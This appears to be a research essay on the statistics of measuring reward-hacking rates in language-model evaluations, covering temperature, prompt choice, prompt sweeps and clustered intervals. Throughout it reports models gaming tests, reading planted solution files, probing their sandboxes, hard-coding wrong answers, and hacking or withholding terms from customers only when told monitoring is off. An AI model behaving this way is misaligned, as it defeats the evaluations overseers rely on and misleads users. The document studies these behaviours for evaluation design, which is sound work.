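A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every possible token, and the software picks token i with probability

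$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature, which the evaluator can often set. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest score, and by convention a temperature of zero means always taking that token. The same prompt then produces the same reply every time, so its hack rate is either 0 or 100%. The first run shows which, and another 999 runs add no information. Reusing one random seed can also make the replies identical at any temperature, as can software that stores replies and returns them for repeated requests.

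Repeats at temperature zero often differ a little. Servers process requests in batches of varying size, which can change how the computer rounds its sums. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one is chosen, and the texts differ from there on. An agent's environment also varies, for example in how long a program takes to run. These differences mostly show whether the model's top choice stays the same under small disturbances. They don't show how often it hacks under the sampling that users get, so an evaluator shouldn't treat 1,000 such repeats as 1,000 draws in a binomial formula. Counting the distinct transcripts is a quick way to check how much the repeats vary.

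Temperature can also change the hack rate itself. Suppose a run turns on one choice between two tokens, and the token that begins a hack has probability p at a temperature of 1. At temperature T its probability becomes

$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

If p is 1%, lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduces the hack rate to 0.14%, and lowering it to zero eliminates hacks. If p is 60%, the same changes raise the rate to 64% and then to 100%. Real runs involve thousands of choices, so the effect will rarely be this simple, but a low temperature can plausibly hide the rare hacks this kind of evaluation looks for.

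### Prompts built to provoke hacking

A model's average hacking rate across a set of prompts can't exceed its rate on the worst prompt in the set. So if an evaluator finds a prompt on which the model hacks at least as often as on any prompt in ordinary use, an upper bound on that prompt's rate is also an upper bound on the average rate in ordinary use. A few hundred runs of that one prompt could then replace a huge sample of harmless ones.

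The ceiling can survive a few exceptions. Let u be the upper bound on the test prompt's rate, and let s be the share of ordinary use that consists of worse prompts. Even if the model hacks every time on those worse prompts,

$$\bar p \le (1-s)\,u + s$$

With u at 0.3% and s at 1%, the ceiling is 1.3%. Most of that comes from s, which repeated runs of the test prompt cannot measure.

The evidence suggests that evaluators may not be good at finding the worst prompt. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in text-based games and tried to raise the pressure by telling models that their existence depended on winning. This made little difference overall, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under pressure. AISI's accidentally unsolvable task was not meant to provoke hacking, yet it led to one of the starkest cases that AISI describes.

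The length of a task may affect hacking more than how tempting the prompt is. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave models chains of tasks in which each step needs the output of the one before. Hack rates were low for chains of one or two steps and rose sharply at five. Thaman attributes the rise to the fifth step being the first whose result the model can't check, because the grader uses hidden data. If that is right, a short, tempting prompt could provoke less hacking than a long, dull task. In a post about the safety of long-running models, OpenAI wants evaluations to match real use in the length of runs as well as in their mix, and it built new tests from failures it had observed in use. Williams and colleagues object more generally that test suites may be too narrow to include the uses that would trigger misbehaviour in a new model.

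A blatant provocation can also make a model treat the prompt as a test. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests on current models. If a model behaves well for this reason, its hack rate on the provoking prompt may be lower than its rate in ordinary use, which would make the supposed ceiling too low.

### A few bad prompts

Repeated runs of one prompt, whether or not they show hacking, don't limit what the average hack rate over other prompts could be unless the evaluator knows something about those prompts. For example, suppose 5% of prompts always cause a model to hack and the other 95% never do, so the average hack rate over prompts is 5%. An evaluator picks one prompt at random and runs it 1,000 times. There is a 95% chance that the prompt never causes hacking, in which case all 1,000 runs are clean and the evaluator reports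 an upper bound of 0.3%, about one-seventeenth of the true average.

The evaluator has a 5% chance of picking a bad prompt and seeing 1,000 hacks in 1,000 runs, which gives an exact two-sided 95% interval of 99.63% to 100%. A harmless prompt gives an interval of 0 to 0.37%. Neither interval contains the average rate of 5%, so the nominal 95% interval has zero coverage for that average. The formula still works correctly, because each interval contains the rate of the prompt that the evaluator ran. Increasing the runs from 1,000 to a million would narrow both intervals without bringing either closer to the average.

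Changing the prompt works much better. If the average hack rate across prompts is 5%, an evaluator who runs 59 randomly chosen prompts once each has a $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%, chance of seeing no hacks. Seeing none would therefore rule out an average rate of 5% with 95% confidence, which even a million runs of one prompt can't do.

The argument also holds when every prompt causes hacking only some of the time. Suppose the model hacks half the time on 5% of prompts and once in 10,000 runs on the rest. The average rate is 2.5%, but 86% of evaluators who run one random prompt 1,000 times would see no hacks.

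There is a general limit behind these numbers. If a prompt has hack rate p, the chance that n runs of it are all clean is $(1-p)^n$, which is never more than $1-p$. Averaging over a random choice of prompt gives

$$P(\text{no hacks in } n \text{ runs}) \le 1 - \bar p$$

and the two sides are equal when every prompt's rate is either 0 or 100%. To rule out an average rate with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs the left side to be below 5% however the hacking is spread over prompts, and this is guaranteed only for averages above 95%. A clean record on one random prompt therefore gives an upper bound of 95% on the average rate, whether it consists of one run or a million.

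If the evaluator chooses the prompt deliberately, the earlier inequality applies. If that prompt makes up 1% of use, nothing is known about the other 99%, so s could be as large as 99% and the guaranteed ceiling is just over 99%.

METR's results for o3 look much like the worked case, since the hacks were concentrated in a few tasks. An evaluator who picked a single HCAST task would very probably have reported zero hacks. Even the suite averages differed by a factor of about 40, at about 30% on RE-Bench and 0.7% on HCAST.

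### From standard tasks to harder ones

Several recent studies have found no reward hacking in one setup and some in another. They mostly used small sets of tasks, so their findings of no hacking should carry over to other setups better than the same finding from a single fixed prompt.

Thaman tested 13 models as agents that could run programs and read and write files. The tasks involved processing data, searching logs, speeding up code and reconstructing damaged data sets. Each task had a standard and a hard version. The hard versions used two to ten times as much data and added decoys, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks, but the opportunities to cheat stayed the same. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones.

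| Model | Hack rate, standard tasks | Hack rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Thaman puts the upper limit of the standard rate at 1.3% for the two Claude models. Sonnet's estimate on the hard tasks is above that limit, but that estimate is also uncertain, and Thaman cautions that such rises from a near-zero rate are not statistically significant by themselves.

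If an evaluator runs both versions equally often and one produces no hacks, the other must produce at least six for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% threshold. Suppose the model has the same hack rate on both versions, so each hack is equally likely to fall in either group. The chance that five hacks all fall in the same group is 1 in 16, or about 6%. For six hacks, it is 1 in 32, or about 3%. At a rate of 1.8%, an evaluator would need about 330 runs of the hard version to expect six hacks.

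Thaman's claim rests on all 13 models together, each of which had a higher hack rate on the hard tasks. If rises and falls were equally likely, this would happen once in 8,192 studies. The result is strong evidence that harder tasks raise hack rates in general, but weaker evidence about Sonnet and Opus in particular, though it would be odd if they were the two exceptions. Roth and colleagues saw the same trend in three games when they made them harder, for example by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two.

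The runs that produced these zeros varied, because Thaman generated different instances of each task and set the temperature to 0.7 for most models. However, rare hacks may have been rarer at 0.7 than they would be at a temperature of 1.

Thaman also made hacking harder by protecting the grading files, restricting file access and verifying each step. Across all models, the hack rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed. A low rate in a well-protected environment can therefore come from the protection rather than the model, and it gives little assurance about how the same model would behave in an ordinary environment.

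### From one exploit to another

Roth and colleagues compared different exploits within the same collection of games. Their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, gives a model a simulated file system alongside each game. In single-player games, the files may include the solution, or source code with a bug that the model can exploit. In two-player games, the model can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. Because Roth and colleagues planted the exploits, software can detect when a model uses one, without a second model as judge. Each run consisted of three games in a row, and each model completed five runs per environment.

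| Model | Reading the solution | Exploiting a bug | Reading the opponent's instructions | Inserting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 read the solution in none of its 55 runs across the eleven environments that contained a solution file, and exploited the bug in seven of its 25 runs (28%) across the five that contained a bug. The upper bound on its rate of reading the solution is 5.3%, and the exact interval for its rate of exploiting a bug is 12% to 49%. If GPT-5.4 had been equally likely to use each exploit when it was available, and all the runs were independent, all seven hacks would fall among the bug runs by chance in about one of every 6,600 studies.

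However, the runs aren't fully independent, because each environment supplied five of them. GPT-5.4's seven hacks could have come from as few as two games, and Roth and colleagues say that some bugs were much easier to find than others. A model may also trigger a bug without meaning to cheat. But the contrast between columns is too large, and appears in too many models, to be explained by these problems. An evaluator who had tested o3 only in the two-player games would have seen no hacking, although o3 hacked in about a third of its single-player runs.

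In another experiment, a much smaller change had a larger effect. Roth and colleagues hid the solution to a Wordle game at six levels of difficulty and ran each model 30 times per level. At the easiest level, the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) included the file's location, and Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every run. At the next level, the file was still in the model's home folder, but the model had to list the folder's contents to find it. Both models' rates fell to zero and stayed there at all the harder levels. An evaluator who skipped the easiest level would have had 150 clean runs per model and an upper bound of 2.0%, even though giving the models the file's location was enough to raise the rate to 100%. Whether reading the file at the easiest level counts as a hack is debatable, because a model could take being told the location as permission.

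Starting every run from scratch can also hide hacking. When Roth and colleagues let three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of earlier games, the models often needed several games to discover the exploit. After hacking once, they almost always hacked again. Evaluators could therefore learn little about a long session from a thousand separate single games.

Instructions can also bring the number of observed hacks to zero. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested eight models, with 45 runs per model in each condition. Six models still hacked at least once when given a short instruction not to reward-hack. Six never hacked under a stronger, combined intervention, so at least four models hacked with the short instruction but not with the combined intervention. Even for the same model and setup, zero hacks in 45 runs still leaves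 an upper bound of 6.4% on the hacking rate.

### From monitored runs to unmonitored ones

The sharpest contrast comes from an experiment that prompted a model to behave differently when watched. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V3.1 a system prompt with the hidden goal of getting the highest possible score on coding tests. In the prompt, they told the model to pursue this goal only when no one was watching, and that its developers would retrain it if they caught it doing so. They also warned it that evaluators sometimes pretend not to watch.

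The model then received five coding tasks, each with a written specification and four tests. One test in each set had a wrong expected answer, so correct code could pass only three. To pass all four, the model had to hard-code the wrong answer, against the user's explicit instruction. Each run included a notice that a monitor was either checking the model's code and reasoning or out of service. Haroen and colleagues ran each task 20 times with each notice. They found no hacks in the 100 monitored runs and 16 in the 100 unmonitored ones.

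The monitored runs alone would give an upper bound of 3.0% on the hacking rate, about a fifth of the unmonitored rate. More monitored runs would not have helped much, because the model's behaviour depended on what it believed about the monitor. In 48% of unmonitored runs, the model accepted in its reasoning that the monitor was down, and it hacked in a third of those runs. It never hacked in runs where it doubted the notice.

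Haroen and colleagues then trained the model on invented documents that made such notices seem trustworthy. The unmonitored rate rose to 58%, while the monitored rate stayed at zero. The 16% was therefore also too low an estimate of the unmonitored rate when the model treats the notices as reliable, and Haroen and colleagues consider even 58% a lower bound.

The researchers told the model to behave this way, so none of these percentages estimates a natural hack rate. Before building it, they looked for the same pattern in 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and none reliably showed it. Their experiment shows that a model can have a clean record under monitoring and still hack often elsewhere, but not how often this happens in models that nobody has set up to do it.

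A second experiment came somewhat closer to a natural case. It used a version of OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120B that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to seek reward. The prompt described the oversight but gave the model no hidden goal. The test measured honesty rather than reward hacking. A customer asked a sales assistant about drawbacks, and the model could withhold the awkward cancellation terms. It withheld them in about 1% of monitored runs and 9% of unmonitored ones. After training on documents that supported the oversight notice, it withheld them in well below 1% of monitored runs and 33% of unmonitored ones.

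Clean runs of a monitored prompt are evidence that a model doesn't hack regardless of who is watching, and more runs strengthen that evidence. Haroen and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in concluding that good behaviour in a test of this kind is no evidence against misalignment. But a model that never hacks and a model that hacks only when unobserved would produce the same clean record, so we can't distinguish them by repeating the monitored prompt.

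## How rates change when the prompt is varied

To measure how much a hack rate depends on the prompt, an evaluator can repeat the same tasks under many prompts. This design, called a prompt sweep, comes from work on capability tests by Sclar and colleagues (2023) and Mizrahi and colleagues (2024). Most of the evidence on reward hacking so far is from sweeps that change the content of the model's instructions, and very little is from sweeps that only reword them.

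### Paraphrases and changed instructions

A paraphrase leaves the task, rules and incentives unchanged. In the game experiments by Roth and colleagues, "Your goal is to win the game" and "Play the game with winning as your objective" are paraphrases. A prompt that also requires the model to follow the rules, or threatens to replace it if it loses, changes the instructions.

If paraphrases of a prompt produce different hack rates, the rate from any one of them depends partly on arbitrary wording, so an average over several is a better estimate. A model that hacks less once the prompt forbids hacking may simply be following instructions, and each rate is correct for its own prompt. An average of those two rates would apply to a mixture of instructions that may not match anyone's actual use.

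Rewording a prompt can easily change its instructions by accident. Roth and colleagues wrote three versions of their strongest threat. In all three they threatened to replace a losing model with another, but in only one did they add that the loser would be shut down. They also wrote three versions of a ban on hacking for games in which they had planted a bug, and only one version mentions bugs. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how original models' descriptions of alien creatures are, has five hand-written rewordings of its request, one of which adds that the creature "evolved" on its planet. These differences are small, but a model looking for a loophole might treat a ban on "bugs" differently from a request to play fair.

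### Building a sweep

Before writing any variants, the evaluator should list what has to stay the same across them. For reward hacking, the list should cover the goal, the rules, the stated consequences, any hint that an exploit exists, and any mention of monitoring. People can then write the variants, or a language model can generate them in bulk.

Someone also has to check that the variants keep their meaning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a study of paraphrased training text, used one language model to accept or reject each paraphrase and a second to check the decisions. The second model rejected only 1–2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. In two test conditions, it rejected 68 such paraphrases, nine of which had changed the intent of the original. The opposite disagreement was more common, with the second model accepting many paraphrases that the first had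 rejected. A strict judge therefore keeps the meaning stable but may leave only variants that closely resemble the original. A general check of meaning may also miss details that matter here, such as the difference between "solve the problem" and "make the tests pass", so the judge should check each item on the list of fixed features.

The evaluator should fix the set of prompts before seeing any results. Suppose a model hacks in 2% of runs whatever the wording, and an evaluator tries 20 wordings with 50 runs each. There is an 80% chance that at least one wording will produce three or more hacks, a rate of at least 6%, and another will almost certainly produce none. An evaluator who chose what to report after seeing the results could report either rate, or present the gap between them as an effect of wording.

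Evaluators should interleave runs under different prompts in random order. If all the baseline runs happen in one week and all the variants in the next, a change to the model or its tools will look like an effect of the prompt. This is a realistic risk when companies serve models over the internet and update them without notice.

Finally, the baseline prompt needs many repeats, to show how much results vary when nothing changes. If each wording gets r runs, the observed rates will spread out even if the true rates are identical. Roughly,

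$$\text{variance of observed rates} \approx \text{variance of true rates} + \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{r}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average rate. In the example above, the last term alone gives the observed rates a standard deviation of two percentage points. Only spread beyond that is evidence that wording matters. The size of the groups matters too. The average gap between two groups of four runs is larger than the gap between two groups of twenty, so an evaluator should compare each variant with baseline groups of the same size.

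Comparing different instructions is also difficult because a new instruction often changes several things at once. One solution is to vary a single feature in steps. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses five prompts that range from a request to hack, through a neutral prompt, to a warning that only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would hack. However, even the neutral prompt describes hacks that models have used, so it isn't equivalent to a prompt that never mentions hacking.

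### Strict and loose prompts on impossible tasks

The largest effects come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). *ImpossibleBench* alters the tests in programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. A correct program must fail such tests, so any run that passes them is a hack. One set has 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, and each task includes two tests that require different answers to the same input.

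Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which forbade changing the tests:

- Prompt A asked the model to implement the specification and pass all tests.
- Prompt B left out the words about passing the tests.
- Prompt C asked the model to point out flawed tests and said that a correct program mattered more than passing them.
- Prompt D told the model to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not shape its code to pass.

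OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 both hacked more than 85% of the tasks under prompts A and B. Under prompt D, o3's rate fell to 33% and GPT-5's fell from a high of 92% to 1%, so changing a few sentences in the prompt reduced GPT-5's hacking about ninetyfold. GPT-5 hacked one of 103 tasks under prompt D, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.02% to 5.3%, still far below 85%. The four prompts made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original, solvable tasks, so evaluators could not have learned from those scores how much the prompts changed the hacking.

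Both models hacked most of the tasks under prompt B, at rates similar to those under A, even though only A told them to pass all tests. This suggests that the hacking under A was not just obedience to that instruction. However, the models received feedback on failed tests under B and could submit up to ten times, so the setup may have implied the same goal.

The effect was much smaller on a second set of 349 tasks, which Zhong and colleagues built from real bugs in open-source software. Switching from a strict prompt like D to a looser one like B raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. If the two sets of runs were independent, the rise for GPT-5 would be too large to attribute to chance, but the rise for Opus would not. Letting models end a run by asking for human help had a larger effect on these tasks, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from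 49% to 12%, though Opus's rate changed much less.

Zhong and colleagues used the strict prompts for their main results, after a long search for wording that minimised cheating. This choice is reasonable for measuring how much hacking persists despite good instructions, but it makes the published rates, including those for other models, a poor guide to how the models behave under a casual prompt.

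### Anti-cheating prompts on cyber tasks

In July 2026 the security company Dreadnode published a broader test, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), which ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks under three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The "standard" prompt included an instruction to solve the task legitimately, without searching for the solution online or reading the flag from the surrounding system. The "severe" prompt added a notice that the evaluation was monitored, a list of prohibited actions, and a threat of automatic failure even for a correct flag.

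This produced 1,518 transcripts. A language model audited each one, a program searched for patterns the model might have missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Kouremetis and colleagues excluded the 23 standard-prompt runs of Grok 4.20 because it mostly stopped without attempting the tasks. The table shows how many tasks some of the models tried to cheat on.

| Model | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
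|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 of 23 | 2 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 of 23 | 7 of 23 | 2 of 23 |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 of 23 | excluded | 10 of 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 23 | 16 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 4 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 4 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 23 | 3 of 23 | 3 of 23 |
| All models | 167 of 506 (33.0%) | 90 of 483 (18.6%) | 43 of 506 (8.5%) |

Cheating attempts fell sharply overall, and most of the models attempted less. The fall also changes which models look trustworthy. Without an anti-cheating instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat the most and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second least. Under the severe prompt, Opus made no attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was unchanged and now tied for fifth highest. However, Opus had only 23 runs under that prompt, so the upper bound on its rate is still 12%.

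Kouremetis (2026), in a blog post also called *Every Model Cheats*, wrote that the anti-cheating prompts increased cheating in four models. The full paper treats the increases as noise. In its results, only Gemini 3 Flash attempted to cheat on more tasks under either prompt than at baseline, though a few other models had one or two more successful cheats. Gemini 3 Flash's increase, from 7 tasks to 16, coincided with unusually long sessions. It was also the most extreme of 43 comparisons with the baseline, and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The same model made no attempts under the severe prompt, which would be odd if warnings in general made it cheat more.

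Each model ran each task only once per prompt, so Kouremetis and colleagues estimated the noise indirectly. They looked at tasks where a model didn't cheat under either of two prompts and found that the result changed between pass and fail 18.9% of the time. Over 23 tasks that means about 4.3 changes, in random directions, so the number of passes can differ by about four between two identical runs of the test. They advise readers to ignore differences of four tasks or fewer for any one model. The rule is sensible, but the variation in pass results is only a rough guide to the variation in cheating.

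The prompts also changed how models cheated. Cases of searching the web for solutions fell from 161 at baseline to 25 under the severe prompt, while cases of probing the surrounding system rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that hadn't probed the system at baseline did so under the severe prompt. That prompt named specific files and commands, so it may have suggested this behavior to some models. It also told models they were being monitored, and a low rate under monitoring may not carry over to unmonitored work, as with the DeepSeek model that Haroen and colleagues tested.

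### Why an earlier audit found 0.3%

Kouremetis and colleagues contrast their 33.0% with the 0.3% of Cybench logs in which Hamin and Edelman found cheating. They also cite an audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues, who found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. The three percentages have different numerators and denominators. The next table shows the Dreadnode results recalculated to match each earlier audit.

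| Measure | Earlier audit | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful cheats, share of all runs | 0.3% | 15.4% | 6.2% | 2.2% |
| Successful cheats, share of passes | 3.4% | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Attempts to cheat, share of all runs | not counted | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

The gap between 0.3% and 33.0% is about 110-fold. Counting only successful cheats cuts it to about 50-fold, so the definition explains about a factor of two. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may include anti-cheating instructions by default. The table is consistent with this, since the severe prompt brings the figures down to about seven times Hamin and Edelman's rate and less than twice that of Stein and colleagues. But the studies also used different models, and the Dreadnode agents had web-search tools and only medium-difficulty tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues counted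 any search that named the challenge or the competition, whereas Stein and colleagues counted only confirmed use of a published solution. The data don't show how much of the remaining gap is due to the prompt.

### A rule that changed little

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker effect. The study tested seven models on small machine-learning tasks with shortcuts planted in the data. In one task, many rows came from the same user or device, so a model could look up other results from the same source instead of learning a general pattern. This raised the score on the public test but failed on hidden data with new users.

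In half the runs, the prompt's only stated goal was a good score. In the other half, the prompt also included a "validity rule" that improvements from "leakage, duplication, entity overlap" or similar shortcuts did not count. This wording named two of the three planted shortcuts almost exactly, but the hack rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 2.9 to 9.5 percentage points.

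Prasad and colleagues could match runs closely, because they had generated each data set from a random seed and given the same one to a model under both prompts. In 552 matched pairs, two AI judges agreed on the verdict for both runs:

| | Hack with the rule | No hack with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hack without the rule | 282 | 55 |
| No hack without the rule | 27 | 188 |

With the rule, 55 pairs changed from hacking to honest and 27 changed from honest to hacking, a net change of 28 pairs, or 5% of the total. Unless the rule somehow encouraged hacking, the 27 changes must be ordinary variation between runs. Such variation should also produce changes in the honest direction, so the rule should not be credited with all 55. If the rule had no effect and the pairs were independent, a split as uneven as 55 to 27 would occur about three times in a thousand, so the rule probably has an effect,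 but a small one. Repeating the baseline prompt on the same data sets would have measured the ordinary variation directly.

The small average drop depends heavily on one model. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while the other six models' rates fell by an average of 3.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points, though the confidence interval for that change includes zero.

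One likely reason a ban worked so much less well here than on Cybench is that searching for a published solution is an obvious act, while using a pattern in the data looks like normal modelling. The judges could also count a submission as a hack if the model had arrived at it through ordinary optimisation. But a lack of awareness can't fully explain the difference. Prasad and colleagues examined 238 pairs in which the model hacked under both prompts. The models explicitly questioned the validity of their method in 9.7% of these cases without the rule. This rose to 26.5% with the rule, and the models still submitted the result.

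Prasad and colleagues' early experiments show how small prompt studies can mislead. In an open-ended task of training a language model, a model cheated in two of three runs, but in none of three when the prompt included an instruction to keep a log of experiments. If the instruction had no effect, and two of the six runs involved cheating, both would fall in the group without the instruction one time in five. All the BaitBench prompts include an instruction to keep a log, yet 57% of runs involved hacking.

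They then asked four models to label each logged experiment as valid or invalid. The number of runs with hacking rose from 35 of 71 to 40 of 71. Most of the increase came from Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments under the original prompt but recorded some in every run under the new one. Among runs with at least one experiment, the hacking rate barely changed, from 55.6% to 56.3%. A new prompt can change whether a model does the task at all, as with Grok 4.20 on Cybench, so a sweep should report how many runs were real attempts under each prompt.

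### Short rules, long rules and threats

An August 2026 study by Francesca Gomez, *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a short rule and a longer one. Gomez gave eight models nine coding problems with faulty automatic checkers. Each model attempted each problem five times under each condition, for 360 runs per condition. Without any rule, the models hacked in 23.6% of runs.

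The prompt-only condition added a few sentences that defined reward hacking and told the model not to complete a task if it couldn't do so honestly, which reduced the rate to 16.9%. Another condition supplied a policy document with the same definition, a similar instruction about conflicts, and a long list of prohibited behaviours, and the rate was 9.7%. Both conditions gave the model much the same rule, so the difference suggests that detail matters, although the list also covers cases that the definition leaves open. Combining the policy with a tool for reporting faulty tests reduced the rate to 5.3%.

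The average for the short rule combines seven models that hacked less with one that hacked more. The combined rate for the seven fell from 23.5% to 12.4%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 11 hacks in 45 runs to 22. In a single comparison between independent runs, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But this is the most extreme of eight comparisons, and the 45 runs cover only nine problems. Gemini 3.5 Flash also hacked slightly more than its baseline with the policy alone and with the reporting tool alone. It is hard to say whether the short rule caused the increase, but there is little sign that it reduced hacking in this model.

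Roth and colleagues tested rules and threats in three single-player games (Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle), each with a solution file and a bug that the models could exploit. Five models played each game ten times at each level of instruction. Hack rates fell in every model as the prompt went from only asking for a win, to requiring the model to follow the rules, to forbidding hacks, but they did not reach zero even under the ban.

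The threats made little difference, but the experiment could only have detected a large effect in any one model. With 30 runs per model at each level and a hack rate of around 30%, the difference between two levels has a standard error of about 12 points, so a real change of 10 or 15 points could easily go unnoticed. The threatening prompts also asked the model to win quickly and warned of punishment for mistakes. These additions could push the hack rate in different directions, so the small net effect is hard to interpret.

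### What wording alone does

The TextArena experiment comes closest to testing how paraphrasing a prompt affects reward hacking. Each level of instruction had three wordings, and the software picked one at random for each run. But Roth and colleagues report hack rates only by level, so their results don't show whether the wordings had different effects. A new analysis of the same runs could in principle compare them. Each wording had about 50 runs across the five models, enough to reveal differences of 20 percentage points or more when hack rates are near 30%. The lowest levels of the rule and threat scales use the same three sentences, so any gap between their hack rates would be a direct measure of noise.

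Random selection helps even when nobody analyses the wordings separately, because the reported rate is an average over three wordings and so depends less on the quirks of any one of them. But three is a small sample of the possible wordings, and a confidence interval for the average has to allow for that.

Evidence about other kinds of behaviour is more direct, but messy. In July 2026, participants in an AI safety training programme spent five days testing how rewording prompts affected 14 models. Their three tests covered honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A language model generated 26 variations of each prompt, ranging from typos and formatting to changes of tone and framing. The participants ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

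They expected larger models to be less sensitive, and deeper changes to have more effect than typos. Neither pattern appeared. Most variations raised the scores of some models and lowered those of others. On the sycophancy test, though, almost all the models' scores changed more between wordings than between repeats of the same prompt, and the evidence for this was weaker on the other two tests. Only presenting a request as hypothetical had a consistent effect, which was to increase sycophancy, especially in the less capable models. This is arguably not a paraphrase, since a model may reasonably treat a hypothetical request differently from a real one.

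The project was too small to support much more than this. It used only two or three original prompts per test. The honesty and persuasion tests counted each answer as either good or bad, so four runs of a variation could give only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. With 26 variations, 14 models and three tests, there are 1,092 comparisons, and about 55 of them would look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if wording never mattered. Many scores were also close to the top or bottom of the scale. This problem is severe for a rare behaviour like reward hacking, because a rate near zero can barely fall, and a few runs will seldom show a rise.

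Wording also affects scores on tests of ability and creativity. In *AlienBench*, one model's average originality score was lowest with the original prompt, at 5.16, and ranged from 5.27 to 7.97 with the five rewordings. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) rephrased the answer options in multiple-choice tests and scored each option by its most natural wording. Accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points in one case and rose by 4.0 in another. Wording probably affects reward hacking too, but we can't estimate the size of that effect from these results.

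A proper test would be expensive. If a model hacks in 1% of runs under one wording and 3% under another, an evaluator would need about 760 runs per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those runs would cost about $80,000 per wording with Claude Fable 5.2 on OWE-Bench, while the entire 14-model project cost about $80 to run. The best place to start is therefore with cheap, short tasks on which models hack fairly often, because a few hundred runs per wording could show whether paraphrases change those hack rates by a tenth or by a factor of three.

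Until someone does this, it is sensible to draw a wording at random for each run and record it. This requires no more runs than using a single prompt, and it lets other researchers combine the results later.

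## Intervals when runs are not independent

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 prompts 50 times each and finds no hacks. If the 1,000 runs were independent, the upper limit of the Wilson interval would be 0.4%. But if 5% of prompts always caused hacking and the rest never did, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 20 prompts would still produce no hacks 36% of the time. Runs of the same prompt share whatever about it encourages or discourages hacking, so 50 of them provide less evidence about prompts in general than 50 independent runs would.

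Health researchers have the same problem when they survey many people in each of a few villages. *Geostatistical analysis and mapping of malaria risk in children of Mozambique* notes that neither the Wald nor the Wilson interval is designed for clustered samples.

### The design effect

Suppose the evaluator draws J prompts at random from a large set and runs each one m times. The prompts' true hack rates vary around an average $\bar p$ with variance $\sigma_b^2$, the between-prompt variance. Runs of the same prompt also vary, because each either contains a hack or doesn't, and the average of this within-prompt variance is $\sigma_w^2$. The variance of the observed average rate is then

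$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Jm}$$

Extra repeats shrink only the second term. The first term reflects which prompts the evaluator happened to draw, so only more prompts can reduce it.

The two variances add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, the variance of a single run of a random prompt. The share that comes from differences between prompts is the intraclass correlation, ρ:

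$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Replacing $\sigma_b^2$ with $\rho\,\bar p(1-\bar p)$ and $\sigma_w^2$ with $(1-\rho)\,\bar p(1-\bar p)$ gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{Jm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The fraction is the ordinary binomial variance for Jm independent runs. The bracketed term is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates that variance. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

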